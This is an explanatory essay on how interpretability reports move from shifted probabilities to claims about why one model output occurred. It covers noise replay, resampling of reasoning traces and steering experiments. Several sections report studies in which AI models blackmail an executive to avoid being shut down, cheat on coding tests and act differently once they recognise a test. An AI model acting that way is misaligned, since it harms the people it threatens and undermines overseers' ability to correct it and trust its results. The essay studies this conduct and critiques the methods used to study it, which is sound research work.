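Suppose the model in the running example goes on to explain its answer, and mentions cost in 90% of explanations after "yes" and 10% after "no". If the feature affects only the first word, switching it off lowers the probability that the explanation mentions cost from 0.58 to 0.26, a change of 0.32. Changing the first word from "yes" to "no" lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.10, a change of 0.80, so the randomly sampled word affects the rest of the text more than the feature does.

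In a real network, the feature may also act directly on later words. Switching it off for one step is a different intervention from switching it off for the whole answer, so anyone making a causal claim about a long text has to specify which one they mean.

### How small differences grow

Suppose we switch off a feature, keep the random numbers the same, and find that each text token has a 1% chance of changing if all earlier tokens are unchanged. The chance that the whole text is still identical is 78% after 25 tokens, 37% after 100, and less than 1% after 500. After the first change, the network's input also includes different text, so further changes become more likely.

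Rounding errors can start this process even under greedy decoding. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) compared runs that differed only in batch size, 1 against 32. With 16-bit numbers, the runs picked different text tokens within 4 to 14 steps on all three prompts, and 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens differed. With 32-bit numbers, the runs stayed identical for all 128 steps. Reproducing a text exactly therefore requires the same arithmetic as well as the same random numbers.

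*Chaos in reason* (2026) traces the growth of such differences to attention, the mechanism by which a network uses earlier parts of the text. The experimenters perturbed the prompt by about one part in 10,000 and varied the window of text that each text token could attend to. When each text token could attend only to itself, the perturbation could not spread. With windows of intermediate length, two runs could produce the same text tokens until the perturbed prompt was outside the window, after which they never diverged.

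*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that most of the likely alternatives to a text token make only superficial changes to a text, but that a few change what it goes on to say. For example, a model answering "Who is the current British head of state?" might first write that the current year is 2021 or 2024. The answer then depends on which year the sampler drew.

### Two ways to run a text again

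Researchers can study a long output by noise replay or by resampling. With both methods, they change something and let the model write the rest again.

| | Noise replay | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | Those of the original run, recorded or inferred | New ones for every run |
| Question | How would this answer have gone? | How do answers go from this point? |
| Result | An alternative version of one text | A distribution over many texts |
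| Requirement | A model of the sampler | The ability to restart the model at a chosen point |

Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a story by Llama 3 8B-Instruct. Captain Lyra searches for an island that grants a wish, finds treasure there, and loses everything. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new random numbers, the story soon became one about a sea goddess and eternal youth. With the original random numbers, it stayed almost the same until the captain reached the island, where she wished for her lost love to return, and he did.

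With this sampler and these random numbers, the story would have ended happily if the captain had been called Maeve, so the name "Lyra" was a but-for cause of the sad ending. But it doesn't follow that the name makes sad endings more common. To find out, we would have to resample many stories with each name.

Other small changes had different effects. When the researchers deleted "trusty" from the description of the ship, only the last few words of the story changed. When they renamed the ship, a storm and a rival captain appeared.

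In a larger test, Chatzi and colleagues collected answers to 2,000 questions from Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They made two edited versions of each answer, one with a randomly chosen text token replaced in the first half and one with a token replaced in the second half, and regenerated the text after each replacement. Across the resulting 4,000 texts per model, replayed continuations had a smaller edit distance from the originals than resampled ones did. This held at every temperature they tried and with top-k and top-p sampling, where Gumbel-max may lose its counterfactual stability. Replay with an inverse-CDF sampler also kept texts closer to the originals than resampling did, but not as close as Gumbel-max replay did.

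In another experiment, they asked the models to invent census records. The men and women Llama invented had the same median income. The researchers then changed each person's sex and reused the same sampling noise. Most men would have earned the same or less if they had been women, and most women would have earned the same or more if they had been men. The effects varied more when the model also rewrote everything between sex and income, including occupation, than when the researchers kept those details fixed.

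The second version includes indirect effects through the text, such as when changing a person's sex changes their occupation, which then changes their income. New draws would have given the same average effects, but replay also gives a specific alternative for each invented person.

### Replaying sentences after an edit

Ravfogel and colleagues used replay to examine interventions on the network itself. They worked with GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B and compared several kinds of change:

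- the MEMIT edit that moved the Louvre to Rome, and another that moved the koala's habitat to New Zealand;
- steering activations toward truthfulness or from one gender to the other;
- instruction tuning, which trains a model further on examples of following instructions.

They tested each change for side effects, as described earlier, on 500 Wikipedia sentences mostly unrelated to the change. MEMIT altered the completions least, while steering for gender altered completions unrelated to gender.

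Instruction tuning produced some odd pairs of outputs. In one, the original model described Richard Joseph Grosh as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission born on October 28, 1935, while the tuned model described him as a politician born on October 24. Grosh was an academic, so the intervention replaced one false occupation with another.

The researchers also tested sentences that the Louvre edit was supposed to change. They had the original model write about the museum and kept 75 sentences that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. After replay in the edited model, 54.6% placed the Louvre in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Under the assumed sampler, 54.6% estimates the average probability of necessity, which is how often "Paris" would have disappeared if the edit had already been in place. The sentences that kept "Paris" may reflect noise that strongly favored "Paris"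 or an edit that left "Paris" fairly probable, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the final texts alone.

Even the successful changes were not minimal. In one original sentence, the Louvre was established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre, while in its counterpart it was established in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the edit had side effects, or that the model associates each city with different continuations. To separate these explanations, we could write "Rome" into the sentence by hand, leave the network unedited, and replay the same noise. If the pope still appeared, the word "Rome" would have been enough to produce his name.

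### When replay stops being informative

Replay ties each random number to a position in the text. Suppose the noise at position 20 strongly favored "ship". If an intervention adds a token before that point, position 20 falls at a different place in the sentence, where "ship" may make no sense. The old noise still determines the draw, but it no longer keeps the new text close to the original.

How much the two texts differ is also a poor guide to how strong the intervention was. A tiny shift in one early distribution can produce a completely different ending, while a larger shift produces the same text if it doesn't change any draw.

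As with a single text token, the result depends on the assumed sampler. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* reports that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, implements Gumbel-max, so assuming Gumbel-max for text from that sampler matches how the program works.

Replaying tokens can also mislead when their meaning changes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. We ask what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the animal. Gumbel-max replay makes option 2 more likely because the agent chose "2" before, even though that choice was cautious.

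The proposed remedy carries over the meaning of the action instead of the token. Researchers classify the original action as cautious or courageous, infer what that implies about the noise behind the classification, and predict whether the agent would have been cautious in the jungle. They then choose among the actions with the predicted meaning. In tests on a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, this preserved the meaning of the original better than token-level replay did. It also gives the right probabilities when averaged over the noise. But no random number in the computer determines whether the agent is cautious, so the method describes the kind of action the agent would have taken, not the text the program would have produced.

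### Giving two models the same luck

Shared noise has a less controversial use in comparing models. Suppose one model answers a true-or-false question correctly with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5. With independent draws, the first is right and the second wrong 30% of the time, and the reverse happens 20% of the time. With shared noise and a stable sampler, the first is right and the second wrong 10% of the time, and the reverse never happens. The average difference is 0.1 either way, but its variance falls from 0.49 to 0.09, which means measuring the difference takes far fewer questions.

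*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* tested this with several Llama models. On multiple-choice questions about college computer science, comparing the models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters took 40% fewer samples with shared noise for the same accuracy, and comparing more similar models took up to 75% fewer. When two models are very different, their scores are almost uncorrelated even with shared noise, so the benefit disappears.

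A win rate counts how often one model's answer beats another's, so unlike an average score, it depends on how the answers are paired. In the same study, GPT-4o judged answers to 500 open-ended questions. The full 8B model and a compressed 8-bit version tied for first place when the noise was independent, but the full model ranked first alone when the noise was shared. A win rate is therefore ambiguous in the same way as a claim about what one answer would have been.

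### Rewriting a student's work

Replay can also be useful when its result can't be taken as what would have happened. *Gumbel Machine*, the 2026 study of student writing, aims to show students an improved version of their own work. It treats a student's text as if a language model had produced it, infers the noise, and replays that noise while asking the model for a text with a different score. The setting β controls how strongly the noise affects the result.

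The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to write texts that would earn particular scores, and tested it with and without replay. In the table, similarity runs from 0 to 1, and validity measures how well an automated grader's scores agreed with the intended ones.

| | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: validity | Essays: similarity | Essays: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without replay | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
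| With replay | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

Replay kept the rewrites closer to the originals, but it reduced validity slightly for summaries and greatly for essays. Four teachers compared the replayed rewrites of summaries with rewrites from a simpler method, prompting a model to make minimal edits. They found the replayed version more similar to the student's work in 64 comparisons and less similar in 39, with 97 ties. They did not find it significantly more useful overall.

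A student does not choose words by adding Gumbel noise to logits, so the researchers present their results as counterfactuals under a stand-in for the real writing process. They also depart from ordinary replay by using a β of 0.1 for summaries and 0.05 for essays, which has the same effect as replaying the noise at a temperature equal to β. They chose these values because they worked well, which is a good reason for a teaching tool but not evidence about what a particular student would have written.

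### Resampling a chain of reasoning

Many models work through a problem in a written reasoning trace before answering. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling in *Thought Anchors* to find out which sentences in a trace matter. They took ten difficult mathematics problems that DeepSeek's R1-Distill Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and chose one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

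At every sentence, they let the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. They then compared the final answers:

importance of S = KL(answers without S ‖ answers with S)

A resampled sentence often repeats the original in other words, which would make the original seem unimportant. So they kept only the continuations in which the replacement had a clearly different meaning, as measured by a network that converts sentences to vectors.

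In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first heads toward an answer of 20, since each of the five digits takes up to four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The expected accuracy falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, does not detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model has not yet done the conversion.

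Across the traces, sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt had more influence than calculations. A calculation may be essential to the answer, but if an earlier plan makes the calculation almost inevitable, resampling it will change little.

Resampling from every sentence also shows how the probability of an outcome changes as the network generates the text. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.3 at the start of a trace, and the trace ends with that answer. The probability must have risen to 1, and since the network stayed the same, the sampling draws account for the rise of 0.7. If steering had raised the starting probability from 0.2 to 0.3, it would have contributed much less to the outcome than the draws did.

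This rise is often sudden. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often move from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the trace ends. Later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged, and stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. A feature that becomes active only after this point is unlikely to have changed the answer. If it raises the probability of the final answer from 0.98 to 0.99, its probability of necessity is between 0.01 and 0.02.

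Reading the trace does not reliably reveal which steps are important. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that consequential steps are relatively rare, and that two sentences in which a model checks its work can look equally important when they are not. Models trained to spot consequential steps did reasonably well on incorrect answers but poorly on correct ones.

### Removing an idea that keeps coming back

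If a model can return to an idea later, deleting it once may have no effect, much as a backup component can hide the effect of an ablation. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully dealt with such cases. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to handle them.

The researchers studied a scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive will wipe it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him, and their traces often include statements about the importance of survival. Those statements alone don't show that a wish for self-preservation caused the blackmail. The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence.

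To measure how persistent an idea is, they used a score called resilience:

1. Resample the text from the sentence that expresses the idea.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is close enough, add one to the score, move to that sentence, and resample from there.
4. If no sentence is close enough, stop.

Statements about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. The researchers then measured importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned. For self-preservation, the effect on the outcome was a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. For comparison, a shift of three percentage points between two equally likely outcomes gives about 0.002 nats. Sentences that made plans had larger effects, but this difference did not appear when the researchers removed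 each sentence only once.

Macar and colleagues call this a null finding. It is evidence that writing down a concern for survival did little to produce the blackmail, but weaker evidence about the model's representations. A model could have a goal in its activations without stating it, or keep acting on the goal after the sentence stating it is removed. To test that, researchers would have to intervene on the activations as well.

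The choice of replacement matters here, as it does in ablation. Blackmail rates hardly changed when the researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns, whether the sentences were handwritten or taken from other models or other traces. When the researchers resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the desired meaning, the effects were much larger, and some kinds of sentence eliminated blackmail. A small effect from an inserted sentence may therefore mean only that the sentence did not fit the text around it.

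Another of their experiments tested how a hint in the prompt affects the answer through the generated text. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the suggested wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they took a trace that reached this answer without mentioning the hint, copied its first few sentences into a prompt with no hint, and resampled 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, usually without a sudden jump. The hint had changed many small choices in the text, and those choices continued to affect the answer after the hint was removed.

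A representation could work the same way. If it slightly raises the probability of certain words at each of 100 steps, switching it off only at the last step may have almost no effect, because its earlier influence is already in the text.

### One transcript, many continuations

Resampling from a single transcript still produces a distribution. Suppose an agent's transcript ended in blackmail. Of 100 new continuations sampled after a certain sentence, 60 end in blackmail, compared with 20 of 100 when the model writes a different sentence. These are the probabilities from the running example, so the chance that this sentence made the difference is again between 0.67 and 1.

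The estimates also have sampling error, since each rests on only 100 continuations. Their 95% Wilson intervals run from about 0.50 to 0.69 and from 0.13 to 0.29. At the least favorable values, 0.50 and 0.29, the lower bound on the probability of necessity falls to about 0.42, which is no longer high enough to conclude that the sentence more likely than not made the difference.

Combining the two methods gives more information than either does alone. Suppose someone recorded the noise behind the agent's trace. If we switch off a feature throughout the text and replay the noise, we can find the first text token that changes and see whether the agent still commits blackmail. We can then use the unmodified network to resample the rest of the text many times, both after the original token and after its replacement. If blackmail is much less common after the replacement, the feature influenced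 a token that affects how likely blackmail is. If blackmail is equally common, changing that token did not make it less likely. In that case, if the replay ended without blackmail, the different ending must have come from the feature's effects on later steps, or from chance in how the recorded noise affected the new text.

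## How reports move from shifted probabilities to the cause of one output

Interpretability reports often say that a feature "causes", "drives" or "controls" what a model does. These verbs can describe either a shift in probabilities or the cause of one output, so readers can easily confuse the two. Often the experiment is sound, and the confusion comes from the wording used to describe it or from the transcript the researchers chose to display.

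Two audits suggest that loose causal wording is common. In one, Joshi and colleagues used Pearl's three levels to compare 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. By their main count, 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. A language model did the main annotation with human oversight, and the share ranged from 34% to 66% across seven models given the same instructions. Part of the difficulty is that the verbs have no fixed meaning. The audit's codebook places "encodes" at the highest level, but the same paper's checklist for authors lists it under association.

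Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for sections stating the assumptions under which a causal claim follows from an experiment. Two coders found none in 30 papers, but they read only titles and abstracts, which would rarely mention such a section. A single coder who also searched the main text of ten papers found none either. Lin and Liu's slogan, "Validation is not identification", means that a good test score shows that an intervention changed something without showing that the proposed mechanism was responsible.

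Neither audit deals with the random draw. Joshi and colleagues' highest level combines claims that a circuit is the only one responsible with claims about a single input. A paper could satisfy both audits without explaining why the sampler produced a particular text.

### From a changed logit to a changed output

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found one group of features for Dallas and another for Texas, and inhibited each in turn. They write that inhibiting the Dallas group "causes the model to output other state capitals". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output became "Sacramento".

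If "output" means the most probable word, these results are changes in the top word under greedy decoding, and "causes" is the right verb for that word on that prompt. For a sampled answer, we would also need the probabilities. For instance, if inhibition lowered the probability of "Austin" from 0.9 to 0.3, up to a third of the sampled "Austin" answers might have been the same even with the inhibition.

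In a second case, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for emotions such as "desperate" and "calm" from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report that these representations "causally influence the LLM's outputs". In one test, they asked the model to choose between two activities labeled A and B, recorded which letter had the higher logit, and converted the results from many pairs into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points. If two activities started with equal scores, that increase would make the steered one win about 77% of comparisons.

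An answer wins here if it has the higher logit, by any margin, so moving A from a probability of 0.49 to 0.51 counts as much as moving it from 0.1 to 0.9. The test shows at most that steering makes the steered activity the more probable choice in more of the pairs. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the unsteered result as what the model "typically selects". That is accurate for a model that always takes the higher logit, but a sampled answer could often be the other letter.

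### From a higher rate to the cause of one transcript

Sofroniew and colleagues also used a version of the blackmail scenario from *Thought Branches*, in which another AI system is about to replace the assistant. Without steering, the model blackmailed 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" direction at 0.05 times the typical size of the activations raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 0%. These figures support the claim that steering with "desperate" greatly increases the rate of blackmail in this scenario.

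Anthropic asks in its summary whether the vector is "actually driving this behavior" or only correlated with it, and answers with the steering results. Although "this behavior" could mean blackmail in general, the question follows a transcript in which the vector spikes as the model decides to send its threat, so a reader may well conclude that the spike caused that email. The transcript shows that the vector was active at the time. The steering results come from other runs and show how often blackmail occurs under different conditions.

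A transcript is also a poor guide to what influenced it. In a coding test that the model could pass only by cheating, steering with the "desperate" representation led to cheating without visible signs of desperation, while steering against "calm" led to cheating with outbursts in capital letters. A transcript that shows no desperation is therefore weak evidence that the "desperate" representation was inactive.

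For the coding test, Sofroniew and colleagues show an unsteered transcript in which the model gives up honestly, followed by a steered one in which it cheats. The unsteered model cheated on this task 30% of the time, so the researchers could also have shown an unsteered transcript in which it cheats. Unless the two runs shared their random numbers, the honest run doesn't show what the model would have done in the steered run without steering.

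"Necessary" is another word that can apply to a rate or to a single case. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how some models detect when researchers add a direction for a concept, such as bread, to their activations. It describes certain layers as "causally necessary and sufficient for detection", and measures detection as the share of these injections that the model reports. If removing a component brought that share to zero, the component would be necessary for every detection, but a partial fall would not show this.

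In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers took concepts that the model usually noticed and replaced one part of each concept's vector with the corresponding part from a concept it usually missed. Detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. At most, this shows that the original part of the vector raises the average detection rate. For a single detection, the probability that the replacement would have prevented it could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.92.

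### Testing one transcript with the published rates

Suppose the steered model commits blackmail in one transcript, and we want to know whether it would have done so without steering. If the blackmail rate is 72% with steering and 22% without, the probability that steering made the difference in this transcript is at least (0.72 − 0.22)/0.72, or about 0.69, and could be as high as 1.

So steering more likely than not made the difference, if the rates are exact. But if each rate came from only 50 runs, the lower bound would fall to about 0.40 at the least favorable ends of the 95% Wilson intervals.

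The coding task gives a more precise answer. With "desperate" steering at 0.05, the model cheated 100% of the time, compared with 30% without steering. If every steered run cheats, 30% of them would have cheated anyway, so the probability that a steered transcript would have been honest without steering is exactly 0.7. This figure is the same with replayed draws, new draws or any other coupling, so the dispute about the sampler doesn't affect it. But we can't determine from the published rates whether the transcript on display belongs to the 70% or the 30%.

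### From an artificial push to an ordinary role

An investigator will usually have a transcript from an unsteered model. The comparison is then between the unsteered model, which had a blackmail rate of 22%, and the model with the "desperate" direction subtracted at a strength of 0.05, which had a rate of 0%. Taken at face value, these figures give a probability of necessity of 1, meaning that the subtraction would have prevented every case of blackmail by the unsteered model.

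Subtracting the "desperate" direction brought the blackmail rate to 0%. This is strong evidence that the subtraction prevents blackmail, but it doesn't establish that the model's ordinary "desperate" activity caused it, because an intervention can prevent an outcome without removing its cause. Adding "calm" at the same strength also brought the rate to 0%, and steering with either "happy" or "sad" lowered it. Subtracting a fixed amount of a direction may also remove more of it than was present.

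To test the "desperate" vector's role without steering, researchers would have to remove only the activity that arose without it, for example by returning that activity to its usual level on a similar prompt with no threat. Sofroniew and colleagues did find that, across six versions of the prompt with 50 runs of each, the vector's unsteered activity tended to be higher where blackmail was more common. We would expect this if the vector contributes to blackmail, but a more alarming prompt could also separately increase the vector's activity and the rate of blackmail.

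The strength of an intervention can change the kind of effect as well as its size. Blackmail became more common as the researchers increased the strength of the "angry" vector to about 0.025, then less common at higher strengths. At 0.1, the assistant told the whole company about the executive's affair, which gave away its leverage. Anyone who tested only the highest strength would have concluded that anger reduces blackmail.

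Lindsey and colleagues inhibited features by setting them to negative multiples of their original values, which is more drastic than switching them off. To make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym, they had to add synonym features at six times their normal activation, a strength they call unnatural. The change began to take effect at about four times the normal activation. Such experiments show that later parts of the network respond to these features in the expected way, but they are weaker evidence of how much the features contribute at their normal levels.

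An unusual intervention may change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Lin and Liu say that one assumption behind activation patching is that no such pathways exist. They cite experiments by Makelov and colleagues in which patching a direction that seemed correct changed the behavior as expected, but activating a direction orthogonal to it produced the same change.

The same caution applies to work on introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then injected a concept and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey writes that this method "establishes a causal link" between a model's internal state and its report, which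 is true for the injected states. But Lindsey warns that injection is an unnatural setting for the model, so it is unclear how far the result extends to states that arise in ordinary use.

### From one transcript to a general mechanism

Reports can also move in the other direction, from one well-explained output to a claim about how a model works in general. In the best-known example from Lindsey and colleagues, the first line of a couplet ends with "grab it", and the model, decoding greedily, ends the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Suppressing them there changed the probability of the final word, while the same steering at other positions had no effect.

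The results for this couplet support the claim that features at the line break influenced how the line would end. To test whether the model generally plans its rhymes, the researchers injected a planned word, "rabbit" or "green", into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. This shows that the model usually follows an inserted plan. It is weaker evidence about how often the model makes its own plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

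They describe their case studies as "existence proofs" and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their diagrams describe a simplified replacement model, so they check the main steps by intervening on the original network.

Summaries tend to omit such limits. Sofroniew and colleagues give the 22% blackmail rate for one scenario, while the Anthropic summary gives it for a suite of scenarios. Both mention that the figure comes from an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final version was so likely to recognize the test that it did not blackmail anyone in it. An explanation of the snapshot's behavior therefore might not apply to the model people use.

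### When the step to one output is sound

The simplest case is greedy decoding, with a check that the output changes when the intervention is applied. The transcripts that Lindsey displays were generated at temperature 0. With nothing injected, Claude Opus 4.1 says it detects no injected thought. When a direction for text in capital letters is injected, it says it notices an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. Because there is no random draw, we can say that the injection caused that report. The 20% success rate comes from separate runs at temperature 1 and supports a claim about rates.

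The step is also sound, or nearly so, if the output would have been very improbable without the cause. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. Even if the true rate of false reports were 3.7%, the upper limit of the Wilson interval, at least four in five correct reports would have depended on the injection.

The result was weaker when Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" The injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%. For any one affirmative answer given with the injection, the probability that the injection made the difference is therefore between 0.52 and 1. Only two of the 50 answers hinted that the model had noticed the injected concept.

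Asvin G. and Lindsey measured a shift to near 0 directly from the probabilities. They wrote the beginning of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answer for it and later asked the model whether anyone had done so. The probability that it would answer "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99, depending on the topic. They then replaced the stored activations for the user's question with those from a question that fitted the inserted text. The probability fell below 0.01 for four of the five topics, so on any of these four, the replacement would have changed a sampled "prefilled" to a different answer with a probability of at least 0.98.

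According to the caption, the patch suppresses detection "in every case". For the fifth topic, chemical elements, the probability fell only to 0.16, and the lower bound could be as low as 0.71. "Suppresses" still fairly describes the change in probability, but it would be too strong for a particular answer about mercury.

For outputs with intermediate probabilities, such as the blackmail email, the remaining option is to repeat the original run with the same sampler and the recorded random numbers, but with the "desperate" activity returned to its usual level. If the new text contained no blackmail, the but-for claim would hold for that transcript and that intervention. Ravfogel and colleagues did something similar for the Louvre edit, though they inferred the random numbers instead of recording them. Beckers, who favors a new draw, would object even to reusing recorded numbers.

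Even if the replay still ended in blackmail, the representation might have helped cause the original output, because another representation could have had the same effect in its absence.

### Explaining a model and explaining an incident

A defender of distribution-level claims can reply that none of this is a problem for interpretability. Researchers want to know how a network works, and the network computes a distribution. The sampler is a few lines of replaceable code that have nothing to do with what the model learned. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, state their goal as reverse engineering how models work on the inside. A complete account of the distribution would meet that goal even if nobody ever sampled from it.

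Most decisions developers make also call for distribution-level claims. A company deciding whether to reduce "desperate" activity in a model that millions of people use should care about the blackmail rate, not about how one conversation would have gone. Which causes to report can also depend on the purpose. Mueller suggests including more of the intermediate causes when the aim is to predict how a model will generalize, and fewer when the aim is only to edit or prune it.

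Some claims are only about the distribution. Asvin G. and Lindsey, for example, write that a representation of surprise "causally modulates output entropy". Entropy is a property of the distribution, so the claim doesn't depend on sampling a token, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for an explanation of one word.

This defence works for research on general mechanisms, but not for every use of that research. Someone investigating an incident starts with one email that an agent sent. To decide whether the company that modified the model is responsible, the investigator needs to know whether that email would have existed without the modification. A doubled blackmail rate is evidence, but it doesn't settle that question. Joshi and colleagues give safety verification as another example, which requires knowing whether a given output would have been harmful if nobody had intervened. They add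 that firm answers are exceptionally hard to obtain in practice.

A displayed transcript can illustrate well what a behavior looks like, but it serves as an explanation only if the researchers also report how that transcript would have changed. Because these two uses need different evidence, researchers should make clear which one they mean.

### Wordings and the evidence they need

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
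|---|---|
| "The feature is active when the model cheats" | Activations from runs with and without cheating |
| "The feature makes this word more probable" | The word's probability with and without the feature, for a stated prompt and replacement value |
| "The feature increases cheating" | Cheating rates from many runs with and without the feature, with error margins |
| "The feature normally drives cheating" | A fall in the rate when researchers remove only the activity that arises without steering |
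| "The feature probably made the difference to this output" | A lower bound on the probability of necessity above 0.5, for this prompt and intervention |
| "Without the feature, the model would not have produced this output" | A checked flip under greedy decoding, a probability near 0 without the feature, or a recorded draw replayed through the same sampler |
| "This is the mechanism behind cheating" | Similar results on varied prompts, and tests for backups and other routes |
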